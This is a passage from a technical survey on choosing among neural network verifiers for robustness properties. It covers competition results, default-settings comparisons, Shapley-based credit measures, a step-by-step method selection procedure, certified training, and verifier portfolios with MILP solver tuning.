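- ReluSplitter rewrites a network as an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. SuperSimple proved 28 of these instances, compared with 96 for α,β-CROWN.
- The certified-training benchmark draws six of every ten instances from those that took α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds or that it could not settle at all.
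- SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed to be hard for attacks to find. SuperSimple found none of them and α,β-CROWN found 45.

Technical failures may also have lowered SuperSimple's total. Its developer entered it in every benchmark, but it has no results for eight of the 24. Ladner and colleagues leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance, and they don't discuss these cases individually. Some of the eight were not especially hard. For example, seven tools settled all 62 instances of Collins RUL, which concerns the remaining life of aircraft parts, and SobolBox's sampling-based search found all 17 counterexamples. A working attack would probably have found at least some of them, so a software problem seems more likely than a weakness of the method.

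The missing results can't explain the whole gap between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN. Even if SuperSimple had matched α,β-CROWN on the eight benchmarks where it has no results, it would have settled 2,021 instances, or 60%. The filtering is harder to correct for, because nobody has published results on the removed images. On the benchmarks other than CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and those eight, SuperSimple produced 41% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN, compared with 27% overall. Bounds that take little compute therefore do better than the overall figures suggest, but α,β-CROWN's additional methods still more than double the number of proofs.

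### Speed on easy and hard instances

A simpler method can be slower. SuperSimple took about 6.5 to 9.8 seconds on each ACAS Xu property it could prove, while α,β-CROWN took about 0.3 to 1.5 seconds. α,β-CROWN's use of a GPU probably explains much of the difference. It also starts with bounds that are quick to compute, so it may not need to split on an easy instance.

These times exclude start-up, which the organisers measured separately on trivial networks at 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 3.6 seconds for SuperSimple. Start-up could therefore take longer than the proof when checking a single easy property.

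nnenum was often faster still, without a GPU. It took less than 0.4 seconds on most of the same properties. But its times varied far more on the harder ones: it needed 77.5 seconds for one proof that PyRAT completed in 1.9. On one of the hardest ACAS Xu properties, α,β-CROWN took 12.9 seconds, PyRAT 13.1, Vibecheck 18.1, NeuralSAT 43 and nnenum 67. The other tools did not settle it.

No competition entrant relied on an SMT or MILP solver alone, and Marabou is not among the ranked tools for 2025 or 2026, so the results don't show how a modern solver without fast bounds would compare. An older study includes Marabou.

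### Default settings on 79 networks

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 classifiers from earlier research. They checked local robustness for 100 images per network at nine values of ε, from 0.004 to 0.04. They kept the default settings to imitate a user who installs a tool and runs it. Each instance had a one-hour limit. CPU-based tools had one core and 3 GB of memory, while the others had an 11 GB GPU.

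The table gives the number of instances settled at ε = 0.012, out of 2,500 for each dataset. It covers networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU.

| Verifier | Hardware | Main approach | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | CPU | SMT | 1,001 | 400 |
| BaBSB | CPU | branch-and-bound | 358 | 307 |
| Neurify | CPU | symbolic intervals with refinement | 871 | 915 |
| nnenum | CPU | star sets | 1,754 | 76 |
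| VeriNet | CPU | symbolic intervals with an attack | 1,799 | 841 |
| BaDNB | GPU | branch-and-bound with dual bounds | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | branch-and-bound with joint relaxations | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | branch-and-bound with linear bounds | 2,247 | 1,828 |

β-CROWN settled more than twice as many MNIST instances as Marabou. No tool was best on both datasets, however, and BaDNB came last of the GPU tools on MNIST but first on CIFAR-10.

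Many of these differences come from software errors. On MNIST, β-CROWN returned an error on 251 instances and timed out on only two. All 1,312 of BaDNB's failures were errors. On CIFAR-10, every CPU tool failed with errors on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances, often because it didn't support the network's structure. A low count in the table can therefore mean that a tool couldn't run on a network, even if its method would have worked.

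Marabou's result on MNIST is easier to interpret because its only errors were 906 timeouts and 593 memory failures. It ran on one core with 3 GB of memory and might have done better with more. But when König and colleagues gave nnenum ten times as much memory, most of its memory failures became timeouts.

The GPU tools also used much more expensive hardware. To compare the tools at equal cost, König and colleagues looked up the price of renting similar machines, which was $2.176 an hour with a GPU and $0.0464 without. They divided the GPU tools' one-hour time limit by the ratio of the two prices, 46.9, which reduced it to about 77 seconds. They call this comparison illustrative because it depends on the choice of machines.

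Cutting the time limit from an hour to 77 seconds made almost no difference to β-CROWN, which settled 2,245 MNIST instances instead of 2,247.

### Crediting a tool for what others miss

A count of settled instances doesn't show whether two tools settle the same ones. König and colleagues therefore used two further measures. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one tool in a set V settles. The *marginal contribution* of a tool v is the number that would be lost without it:

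MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v)

Dividing by the sum of all the tools' marginal contributions gives the *relative* marginal contribution.

Suppose tools A and B both settle the same four instances, and tool C settles only one instance, which neither A nor B settles. Removing either A or B loses nothing, because the other settles the same instances, so each has a marginal contribution of 0. C's marginal contribution is 1. Its relative marginal contribution is therefore 1.0, the highest possible, although it settles the fewest instances.

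The *Shapley value* avoids this problem by averaging each tool's credit over every order in which the tools could join the set. In each order, a tool gets credit for the instances that no earlier tool has settled. This is the same as splitting one point for each settled instance equally among the tools that settle it. A and B each get 2 points and C gets 1, so the relative Shapley values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

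Among the three GPU tools on MNIST at ε = 0.012, β-CROWN settled the most instances and had the highest relative Shapley value, 0.42. But its marginal contribution was zero, because each of those instances was also settled by at least one of the other two tools.

In the equal-cost comparison, with all nine values of ε pooled, Marabou had the largest relative marginal contribution on the MNIST ReLU networks, at 0.44, compared with 0.24 for VeriNet and 0.03 for β-CROWN. But β-CROWN settled 18,907 of the 22,500 instances, while Marabou settled only 9,457.

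The 0.44 is a share of the instances that only one tool could settle, which may be a small group. Marabou settled 784 instances that none of the other four CPU tools did, and adding the GPU tools can only reduce that number, so its unique contribution is at most 3.5% of the 22,500 instances. That could still matter to someone who needs every property settled, but it doesn't make Marabou the best first choice.

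Marabou's relative marginal contribution in the equal-cost comparison was only 0.06 at ε = 0.012. Among the CPU tools, its contribution rose steeply as ε increased, and at the largest values it settled at least as many instances as most of the others. Counting only proofs raised its pooled contribution from 0.44 to 0.61. These results suggest that exact search is most useful for proving robustness over larger regions. Marabou contributed nothing on CIFAR-10, although errors prevented it from running on many of those networks.

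The Shapley values König and colleagues report for the equal-cost comparison don't match the paper's definition. nnenum solved 15,144 of the 22,500 instances. Even if the other seven tools had also solved all of those, splitting the credit eight ways, nnenum's relative value would be at least 0.08, but the paper gives 0.03. The marginal contributions are safer to rely on for this comparison.

The study is now a historical record, since it predates Marabou 2.0 as well as α,β-CROWN's newer cutting planes and Clip-and-Verify.

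### Why one GPU tool dominated in 2022

König and colleagues applied the same measures to the 2022 competition and got different results. They divided the benchmarks into fully connected networks, convolutional and residual networks, and more complex networks. In all three groups, β-CROWN was the only GPU tool with a marginal contribution above zero. It settled 11, 28 and 66 instances in the three groups, respectively, that neither MN-BaB nor VeriNet could.

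They attribute the difference mainly to the choice of networks. The 2022 competition tested local robustness on 17 networks, compared with 79 in their study, so a tool's particular strengths were less likely to show up. Developers had also adapted their tools to the competition's benchmarks in advance.

Preparation may matter even more than this suggests, because it lets developers fix errors before the test. In the 79-network study, BaDNB settled 250 CIFAR-10 instances at ε = 0.012 that neither of the other GPU tools could. β-CROWN timed out on only about 20 instances on those networks, so it must have failed on most of the 250 because of errors. Much of the apparent difference in strengths between these tools came from which networks they could run on.

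Even in 2022, β-CROWN, the dominant GPU tool, didn't make exact solvers redundant. On convolutional and residual networks, Marabou settled 36 instances that no other complete verifier did, CPU or GPU, while β-CROWN settled 15 that no other did. The two ran on hardware of roughly equal cost, and β-CROWN settled far more instances overall, 312 against 122.

The competition better shows what a tool can achieve when its developers know the benchmarks and choose the settings. In 2025, teams had to finalise those settings before the organisers released the final test sets, so they could prepare for a type of problem but not for each instance. The default-settings study better reflects what a newcomer would experience with an unfamiliar network, including the risk that the tool won't run. Neither comparison isolates the effect of exact reasoning, because the tools also differ in the hardware they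 run on, how they are programmed and which layers they support.

Both designs also lack a known answer for most instances. If every tool fails on an instance, researchers can't tell whether the property is true but hard to prove, or false with a counterexample that is hard to find. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) addresses this with VeriStress-GT, a program that generates instances whose answers follow from a mathematical proof. Researchers can adjust the difficulty to find where each verifier stops being able to prove true properties.

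## Choosing a method for a given problem by hand

Published rankings combine results from many networks, so the best tool overall may be a poor choice for a particular network. For a single problem, it makes sense to start with methods that take seconds and use their results to choose the next method.

### The procedure in order

1. Check that the tool supports every operation in the network and can express the property.
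2. Run an attack. If it finds a counterexample, stop. If not, record the output that came closest to breaking the property.
3. Compute cheap bounds, first with intervals and then with linear bounds or zonotopes. If they prove the property, stop.
4. Count the neurons that are still unstable and measure how far the bound is from the threshold.
5. Choose a more expensive method:
   - input splitting, if only a few inputs vary
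   - a MILP solver, if few neurons are unstable
   - neuron splitting with fast bounds, if there are many of both
   - a tighter relaxation, if splitting creates new cases faster than the verifier can close them

The attack comes before the bounds because an over-approximation can't refute a property, however long it runs. PyRAT and NNV use this order. Agate instead runs its attack and branch-and-bound in parallel.

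### Preparing the network and the property

The first step rules out many tools. König and colleagues found that most verifiers support only ReLU networks. Bright, one of the 2026 entrants, accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU.

Rewriting an operation sometimes solves the problem. PyRAT replaces max pooling, which takes the largest of several values, with ReLUs. An earlier tool, DNNV, used the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). PyRAT uses max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, which is also exact but needs only one ReLU instead of three. If a and b each range from −1 to 1, the true maximum is 1. The DeepZ zonotope gives an upper bound of 2.5 for DNNV's version and 2 for PyRAT's.

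The way the property is written matters too. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* gives an example in which the verifier must prove y₀ ≤ y₁ from these zonotopes:

- y₀ = 3β₁ + 2β₂ − 2, which ranges from −7 to 3
- y₁ = β₁ + 2β₂, which ranges from −3 to 3

The two ranges overlap, so comparing them doesn't prove the property. But the difference y₀ − y₁ is 2β₁ − 2, which is at most 0, so the property is true. PyRAT adds a layer to the end of the network to compute such differences. Anyone who checks a robustness property by comparing separate score ranges may conclude that they need a slow solver when bounding the difference between the scores would be enough.

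### The four properties of the small network

The small network from the first section uses only sums and ReLUs, so any of the tools can handle it. Its four properties stop at different steps:

| Property | Step that settles it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 1.5 | attack | finds an input with y = 2 |
| y ≤ 4.5 | intervals | upper bound of 4 |
| y ≤ 3.5 | linear bounds | upper bound of 3 |
| y ≤ 2.5 | splitting, MILP or a tighter relaxation | upper bound of 2 to 2.4, depending on the method |

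Even here, a gradient attack fails if it starts in the left triangle of the square, where both neurons are inactive and the gradient is zero. From any of the other three triangles, it climbs to y = 2. A single random start therefore fails a quarter of the time, but the chance that ten starts all fail is about one in a million.

For y ≤ 2.5, step 4 finds two unstable neurons and a bound that is 0.5 too high. Whether 0.5 is a lot depends on how loose the bound is. The attack's best value helps to estimate this, because the true maximum must lie between that value and the bound. With an upper bound B, a threshold c and a best attack value a, the share of this range that a better method has to remove is:

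(B − c)/(B − a)

For y ≤ 2.5 the share is (3 − 2.5)/(3 − 2), or one half. For y ≤ 2.01 it is 99%. In the section on combined methods, neuron splitting took no more work for the second property than for the first, while input splitting took more than three times as much. Neuron splitting or MILP is therefore the better choice when the share is close to 100%, because both can reach the exact maximum. A weak attack makes the share look too small, since a is then well below the true maximum.

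With only two unstable neurons, any of the methods in step 5 proves y ≤ 2.5 almost instantly. On a real network, the choice depends on the features below.

### How many inputs vary

Input splitting works best with few inputs. Halving the range of each of 5 inputs gives 32 boxes, while doing the same with 30 inputs gives about a billion.

Input splitting may be practical even when a network's input layer looks too large for it, because what matters is how many inputs the property allows to vary. One of the competition's benchmarks uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs. Some of the benchmark's properties allow only a single pixel to vary, while others allow every pixel to vary. In the Collins RUL benchmark, the networks have 400 to 800 inputs, but the robustness properties allow only 2 to 16 of them to vary.

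The person who writes the property can also change the number of inputs. The MetaRoom benchmark concerns small camera movements along or around one axis, which a single number can describe, but its properties give each of the 5,376 pixel values its own range. This makes input splitting impractical and allows images that no camera movement would produce. LinearizeNN instead uses a network from earlier research that joins an image generator to an aircraft controller. The combined network has only four inputs, but the verifier has to handle a larger network.

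Network size still matters when there are few inputs. The table gives the number of proofs by three tools in Ladner and colleagues' results.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve (control) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 139 | 137 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 8 | 8 | 0 |

CORA did almost as well as the others on the two benchmarks with small networks but proved nothing on cGAN. Some cGAN networks are vision transformers, so unsupported operations may partly explain this. Splitting the inputs helps only if the bounds on each small box are reasonably tight, which is harder to achieve on a large network.

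Going straight to splitting also makes sense for problems like Cersyve, whose properties cover the whole range of states a controlled system can be in, instead of a small region around one input. SuperSimple, which doesn't split, found all six counterexamples but proved none of the six true properties, while α,β-CROWN proved all six.

### Unstable neurons, depth and activation

The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to whether MILP will work than the total number of neurons. MIPVerify took about 40 times as long on a network with 546 unstable neurons as on one of the same size with 121. But PyRAT's exact encoding left most of the ACAS Xu properties unresolved, even though those networks have only 300 ReLUs. The ACAS Xu input regions are much wider, which tends to loosen the bounds on each neuron. These results suggest that MILP is worth trying with up to a few hundred unstable neurons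 if their bounds are tight, but only with far fewer if the bounds are loose.

ReluSplitter's rewritten networks provide more direct evidence that instability itself makes verification harder. They compute the same function as the originals, so the same properties hold, but those properties are harder for verifiers to prove. The benchmark's proposers triple the time limit for these instances.

A simple count gives every unstable neuron the same weight, though some cause much more error than others. If a neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, the upper line of the triangle relaxation can overstate its output by up to 1. If the input ranges from −0.01 to 2, the error is at most about 0.01. When a few neurons account for most of the error, the verifier can split those or encode them exactly and leave the rest relaxed. The count should also be based on the tightest bounds available, since many neurons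 that appear unstable under interval bounds may turn out to be stable under linear bounds.

Depth is mainly a reason to avoid intervals. Suppose a layer replaces two values v₁ and v₂ with (v₁ + v₂)/2 and (v₁ − v₂)/2. Applying it twice gives v₁/2 and v₂/2, so every two layers halve the true range. If both values start between −1 and 1, the true range after 20 layers is about −0.001 to 0.001, but intervals still give −1 to 1. Zonotopes and linear bounds are exact here because the layers are linear. With ReLUs, they also lose precision from layer to layer, so tightening the bounds in early layers helps in all the later ones.

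A shallow network can still be hard to verify. The safeNLP and SAT ReLU networks have only one hidden layer, but linear bounds alone failed to prove many of their true properties.

The activation function determines which exact methods are available. Sigmoid, tanh and softmax rule out exact MILP encodings and exact star sets. Branch-and-bound with sound bounds still works, but it may no longer be complete. PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for branch-and-bound on ReLU networks.

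Checking a property can require difficult functions even when the original network is simple. In a benchmark on electrical power grids, a plain ReLU network predicts how to run the grid, but checking the prediction against the laws of physics requires sines and cosines. The benchmark includes these functions in the network because the specification format didn't support them. A tool that supports only ReLU could analyse the predictor but couldn't check the property.

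### The size of the region

As a region grows, more neurons become unstable and the error of each one increases. Suppose the region for the small network is a square centred on (0.5, 0) that extends a distance r in each direction. For r up to 0.25, both neurons are active and linear bounds are exact. From there to r = 0.5, where the region reaches the edge of the original square, both neurons are unstable and the upper bound is too high by r − 0.25.

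Real networks have many neurons that become unstable at different radii, so the change is more gradual. The best method for checking robustness around one image often changes as ε grows. Fast bounds are likely to prove the property at small ε, while at large ε the property is probably false and an attack is likely to refute it. Slower methods are most useful in between. If fast bounds prove robustness at ε = 0.1, the network is also robust at every smaller ε, and a counterexample at ε = 0.3 rules out robustness at every larger ε. Searching first for the largest ε that fast bounds can prove and the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds can therefore avoid a lot of exact solving.

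### Networks trained to be verified

*Certified training* makes a network easier to verify. In the interval version, training computes interval bounds on the scores for a box around each training image. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss for the worst scores those bounds allow, which keeps the network's interval bounds tight.

For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and an input box with half-widths r, the exact half-widths of the output are |W₂W₁|r, while interval arithmetic gives |W₂||W₁|r. The two agree when all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. When paths have opposite signs, their effects cancel in the network, but interval arithmetic adds their magnitudes and gives wider bounds.

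The small network has such a cancellation. The input x₂ raises z₁ and lowers z₂, so the two neurons can't both reach 2, but intervals allow them to. If z₁ and z₂ both equalled x₁, the maximum of y would still be 2, and intervals would find it exactly. Training against interval bounds penalises cancellation, along with large weights and wide ranges. Constraining the signs of the weights can have a similar effect, which helps explain why intervals did so well on the mixed-monotone networks in the section on abstract domains.

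For a network trained this way, intervals are a sensible first choice, and they may beat a more complicated domain. By default, PyRAT runs intervals alongside its other domains and keeps the intersection of the results.

But certified training doesn't guarantee that bounds that are fast to compute will be enough. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method, MTL-IBP, which combines the loss on attacked images with the loss from interval bounds. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the results.

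| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

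In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, those runs alone would take about 35 days on one machine.

Surprisingly, the CIFAR-10 networks had fewer timeouts at the larger radius. This is partly because many more images at ε = 8/255 were misclassified or had counterexamples, so they needed no proof. But even excluding those images, the timeout rate was higher at 2/255 than at 8/255 (9.1% versus 3.6% for the standard network, and 19.2% versus 3.7% for the wide one). A probable explanation is that networks trained for a small radius are trained with less weight on the interval loss, because a heavy weight reduces ordinary accuracy, and so have looser bounds. The radius is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless one also knows how the network was trained and for which radius.

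The wide network at 2/255 also shows how timeouts can hide the benefits of a better network. It was more accurate than the standard one but had a lower certified accuracy. If all the unresolved images were robust, that order would reverse, with the wide network reaching 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%.

Coarse domains can still fail on a network trained for certification. Training tightens the bounds only for the kind of region it used. A larger ε than the one used in training can make more neurons unstable, and the input region for a property about rotation or a wide range of states may have little in common with the boxes around the training images. Training against linear bounds also doesn't necessarily make interval bounds tight, since linear bounds can account for cancellations that intervals miss.

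We can't tell from the 2026 results how often intervals alone are enough. The CORA benchmark includes networks with standard, interval-based and zonotope-based training, but Ladner and colleagues combine the results for all three. The benchmark built from Kaulen's six networks deliberately over-represents hard images. SuperSimple proved none of that benchmark's 60 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 27.

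### When to add a tighter relaxation

Tighter relaxations are most useful when there are too many inputs for input splitting and too many unstable neurons for MILP. A typical sign is that the number of open cases in the search keeps growing while the worst bound barely improves. Each case then needs a better bound, and more splitting alone may take too long.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* describes MN-BaB, which adds joint constraints on groups of neurons to a branch-and-bound search. MN-BaB increased certified accuracy by as much as 28% on difficult networks. It weighs the expected benefit of each possible split against how much computation it would take, so it can choose a slightly less effective split that needs much less.

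Cutting planes are another way to tighten the bounds. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) reports that BICCOS generates hundreds of useful cuts and verifies more instances, including on large networks that earlier cutting-plane methods couldn't handle.

### Rules in current tools

Several verifiers already make part of this choice, and their rules mostly agree with the procedure above.

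**PyRAT** splits inputs on smaller networks and problems, and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks, where it uses a GPU. To choose which input to split, it can use the ReCIPH heuristic, which is based on the coefficients that relate the inputs to the outputs. In the zonotope for the small network, y has a coefficient of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which suggests splitting x₁, the better choice for y ≤ 2.5. PyRAT also has an exact domain, hybrid zonotopes, but it relies on a MILP solver and so far scales only to small networks.

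**NNV** moves from loose to exact star sets. It first samples for counterexamples, then runs a relaxed analysis that solves fewer linear programs by using rough estimates for some neurons. If this doesn't prove the property, NNV tries a tighter version, which uses a quick zonotope analysis to find clearly stable neurons and solves linear programs only for the others. It uses exact star sets last. The team chooses the starting point for each benchmark based on network and input size, and may begin with the exact method on a small problem. NNV also has a method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so users need to know which method produced an answer.

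**α,β-CROWN** can use a MILP formulation instead of its usual branch-and-bound on smaller networks. The team's description for the 2026 competition gives no size limit for this and no rule for choosing whether to split inputs or neurons. In the team's own examples, Zhou and colleagues divide one large box of inputs on a problem about stabilising a quadrotor drone, while the β-CROWN experiments split neurons on image classifiers. These examples suggest that a user with a new control problem could reasonably start with input splitting.

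**Vibecheck**, the runner-up in 2026, has the widest range of methods. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built it with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Their competition entry lists the methods without explaining how the program chooses among them, and Bak's blog post of July 2026 is about the development process, but a user can look up the rule in the public code. The results show that its choices work on very different problems. Vibecheck settled every ACAS Xu instance and proved 125 of the CIFAR-100 properties, two fewer than α,β-CROWN. It did less well on Kaulen's certified networks, with 22 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 27.

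NeuralSAT may suit someone who doesn't want to choose a method. Its developers use the same settings for every benchmark, and it still came fourth.

### When a cheap first attempt saves time

Trying a cheap method first adds its running time to every instance but avoids the exact method only on the instances it solves. Let the cheap method take c seconds and solve a share p of the instances. Let the exact method take an average of t₁ seconds on the instances that the cheap method solves and t₂ seconds on the rest. The average time per instance is then:

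- exact method alone: p·t₁ + (1 − p)·t₂
- cheap method first: c + (1 − p)·t₂

The second term is the same in both, so the cheap attempt saves time only if:

c < p·t₁

How long the exact method takes on the hard instances has no effect on the saving, because it has to solve them either way.

For example, suppose the fast method takes 1 second and solves 60% of the instances. The exact method takes an average of 20 seconds on those and 300 seconds on the others. Running the exact method alone takes 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 300 = 132 seconds on average. Trying the fast method first takes 1 + 0.4 × 300 = 121 seconds, only 8% less, even though the fast method solves most of the instances.

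The saving is small because the instances that still need the exact method are harder than average. They make up 40% of the instances and take 300 seconds each, so the new average is 1 + 0.4 × 300, or 121 seconds. Using the exact method's average over all instances, 132 seconds, would give 1 + 0.4 × 132, or about 54 seconds, which overstates the saving.

By the same condition, the fast method in this example saves time as long as it takes less than 12 seconds. If it takes 1 second, it needs to solve only about 5% of the instances, provided the exact method would also average 20 seconds on those.

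A longer sequence needs the same check at each step, with p and t₁ measured on the instances that reach it. Suppose that, after the 1-second method, a 10-second method solves a quarter of the remaining instances, and the exact method would have needed 100 seconds on each of those. The extra step is worthwhile because 10 is less than 0.25 × 100. It saves an average of 15 seconds per instance that reaches it and reduces the overall average from 121 to 115 seconds.

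On ACAS Xu, trying a simpler method first would waste time. α,β-CROWN was several times faster than SuperSimple on the properties both could prove, so running SuperSimple first would slow down the proofs even if it could prove every property. α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU, so the comparison might differ on equal hardware, but users have to choose based on the hardware they have.

The formula assumes that the exact method starts from scratch. If it can reuse the neuron bounds from the faster method, as a MILP solver does, c overstates the time added by running the faster method first, and that run may be worthwhile even when it proves nothing.

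When there are many instances to check, the number that can run at once also matters. König and colleagues note that CPU-based verifiers can run one instance on each core, while a GPU-based verifier uses the whole GPU for a single instance. On a machine with 32 cores and enough memory, a solver that takes 60 seconds per instance on one core finishes an instance about every 2 seconds on average. For a large batch, c, t₁ and t₂ should therefore be average times per finished instance on a fully loaded machine.

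To estimate p, t₁ and t₂, a user can run both methods on a random sample of a few dozen instances. The exact method has to run even on the instances that the faster method solves, since t₁ can't be measured otherwise. If p differs greatly between groups of instances, such as those with small and large ε, each group may need its own sequence. A learned predictor, covered in the next section, can make this choice for each instance.

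## Automatic selection and portfolios of verifiers

A person can choose a method by hand for one problem, but needs a program to choose for hundreds of varied instances. The program can predict which verifier will be fastest on each instance, or run several verifiers and keep the first answer.

### What a good choice is worth

Suppose verifiers A and B each try the same three instances with a limit of 600 seconds. The last column gives the PAR-2 total, a time score that counts an unsolved instance as twice the time limit, here 1,200 seconds.

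| | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | PAR-2 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 10 s | timeout | 1,220 |
| B | 200 s | timeout | 30 s | 1,430 |
| Virtual best | 10 s | 10 s | 30 s | 50 |
| A and B sharing one machine | 20 s | 20 s | 60 s | 100 |

The *single best verifier* is the one with the lowest total running time over all instances, which here is A. The *virtual best* is the total from choosing the fastest verifier for each instance. No real program can guarantee this total, because it would have to know the running times in advance, but the difference between the two totals is the most time that selection could save.

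*Per-instance selection* aims to come close to the virtual best. It measures features of an instance, such as the number of inputs or unstable neurons, and uses a model trained on earlier runs to pick one verifier. A *parallel portfolio* runs all the verifiers at once and stops when one of them proves or refutes the property, so it needs no prediction. In the table, A and B each get half of the machine's compute and run at half speed, so every answer takes twice as long as with the virtual best.

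A single wrong selection can make a selector slower than the portfolio. Choosing B on instance 2 increases the runtime from 10 seconds to 1,200 and the total from 50 to 1,240, which is worse than always using A. The same mistake on instance 1 adds only 190 seconds. If a selector is wrong with probability q on each instance, its expected total is 50 + 2,550q. The selector is therefore faster than the portfolio only if it is wrong less than 2% of the time, even before counting the time to compute the features.

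A program can also run the verifiers one after the other. Running A for 15 seconds and then switching to B gives a total of 65. This works because A either finishes quickly or not at all, which a user would have to learn from earlier runs.

Kareem (2023), in *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, measures a selector by how much of the possible gain it achieves, which is called the *closed gap*:

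(single best − selector) / (single best − virtual best)

A value of 1 means performance equal to the virtual best, 0 means performance equal to the single best verifier, and a negative value means performance worse than the single best verifier. In the example, the portfolio scores 0.96, while a selector that chooses wrongly only on instance 2 scores −0.02.

### Running several tools at once

A portfolio helps only if its members solve different instances or are fast on different ones, and the comparisons in an earlier section found that real tools do differ in this way. *Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) presents a framework that runs four complete verifiers through one interface: α,β-CROWN, nnenum, OVAL-BaB and VeriNet. In the experiments, each tool, and then each portfolio, ran on a whole machine with 32 processor cores and two GPUs.

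The MNIST and CIFAR-10 instances concern local robustness at ε = 0.012, with a limit of five minutes per instance. TLL Verify Bench uses 32 networks with a special lattice structure, and its limit is ten minutes per instance. α,β-CROWN was the single best verifier on all three benchmarks. The total times below count each unsolved instance, including those where the verifier crashed, at the full time limit, with no added penalty.

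| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN alone | Portfolio, default settings | Portfolio, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,500 | 55,210 s, 99 unsolved | 36,929 s, 92 unsolved | 40,024 s, 104 unsolved |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,300 | 168,240 s, 482 unsolved | 152,958 s, 430 unsolved | 265,894 s, 808 unsolved |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | 6,213 s, 10 unsolved | 6,188 s, 10 unsolved | 6,169 s, 10 unsolved |

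On MNIST, the portfolio with default settings was 1.5 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. Most of this gain came from nnenum, which finished first on 90% of the instances the portfolio solved. nnenum's median time was 2.6 seconds, compared with 9.4 for α,β-CROWN, but alone it left 141 instances unsolved. The portfolio combined nnenum's speed on easy instances with the GPU tools' ability to solve more instances overall.

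Sharing the machine also slowed the verifiers less than in the two-verifier example, because nnenum uses only the CPU and the portfolio's two GPU-based verifiers each had their own GPU. A tool running alone may have left the second GPU idle, so the portfolio's gain would probably be smaller on a machine with one GPU.

For each benchmark, a program called Hydra had 24 hours to choose the members of the portfolio. The portfolio then saved far less time than that, about five hours on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. But with default settings, Hydra chose the same three tools every time, leaving out only VeriNet, so a user could run those three without any search.

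For the last column of the table, Hydra spent 90% of its 24 hours tuning the tools' settings. This made the portfolio slower on MNIST and much worse on CIFAR-10, where it left almost twice as many instances unsolved. Spek attributes the failure to three problems:

- Single runs take so long that the search can try each setting on only a few instances.
- Those few instances may not resemble the rest, so the search misjudges the setting.
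- Many combinations of settings make a tool crash. When Spek ran α,β-CROWN with random settings on random MNIST instances, 30% of the runs ended in an error.

Spek built each portfolio for the benchmark used to test it, so the results do not show how it would perform on unfamiliar networks.

### Tuning a MILP solver

Tuning worked better when it was confined to the MILP solver inside a verifier. König describes a study, which first appeared in 2022, of MIPVerify and Venus, two verifiers that use the commercial solver Gurobi. Venus adds its own ways of pruning the search. Both verifiers had used Gurobi's default settings, although Gurobi has 62 settings that can affect its speed on these problems.

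No single combination of settings was much better than the default on average. One combination ran 500 times faster than the default on one instance but timed out on another that the default solved. König therefore used Hydra to build portfolios of up to four combinations, each running on its own core.

Hydra adds one member at a time and gives a candidate credit only for instances on which it beats the existing portfolio. Suppose a portfolio already contains verifier A from the example. A verifier that takes 100 seconds on every instance has a total of 300, much better than B's 1,430. But adding it to A reduces the combined total only to 120, while adding B reduces it to 50, so Hydra would add B. (These totals assume that each verifier runs at full speed.)

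The table shows mean CPU times over the instances that at least one method solved. When a method fails to solve one of these instances, its time is counted as ten times the time limit, a scoring rule called PAR-10.

| Verifier and benchmark | Default settings | Portfolio | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MNIST network with one hidden layer | 20,117 s | 8,478 s | 17.66% | 14.96% |
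| MIPVerify, MNIST network with two hidden layers | 2,969 s | 1,844 s | 1.57% | 1.38% |
| Venus, MNIST network with one hidden layer | 6,534 s | 636 s | 9.76% | 6.10% |
| Venus, MNIST network with two hidden layers | 1,975 s | 272 s | 1.63% | 0.58% |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | 1,314 s | 443 s | – | one fewer than the default |

König's headline gains on the network with one hidden layer are 4.7-fold for MIPVerify and 10.3-fold for Venus. The MIPVerify figure compares the portfolio with default Gurobi on 32 cores, which used 39,772 CPU seconds. The gain is only 2.4-fold against default Gurobi on one core, which is a stronger baseline. For Venus, the portfolio also switched off the verifier's own cutting planes so that Hydra could tune Gurobi's, and some of the 10.3-fold gain may come from that change.

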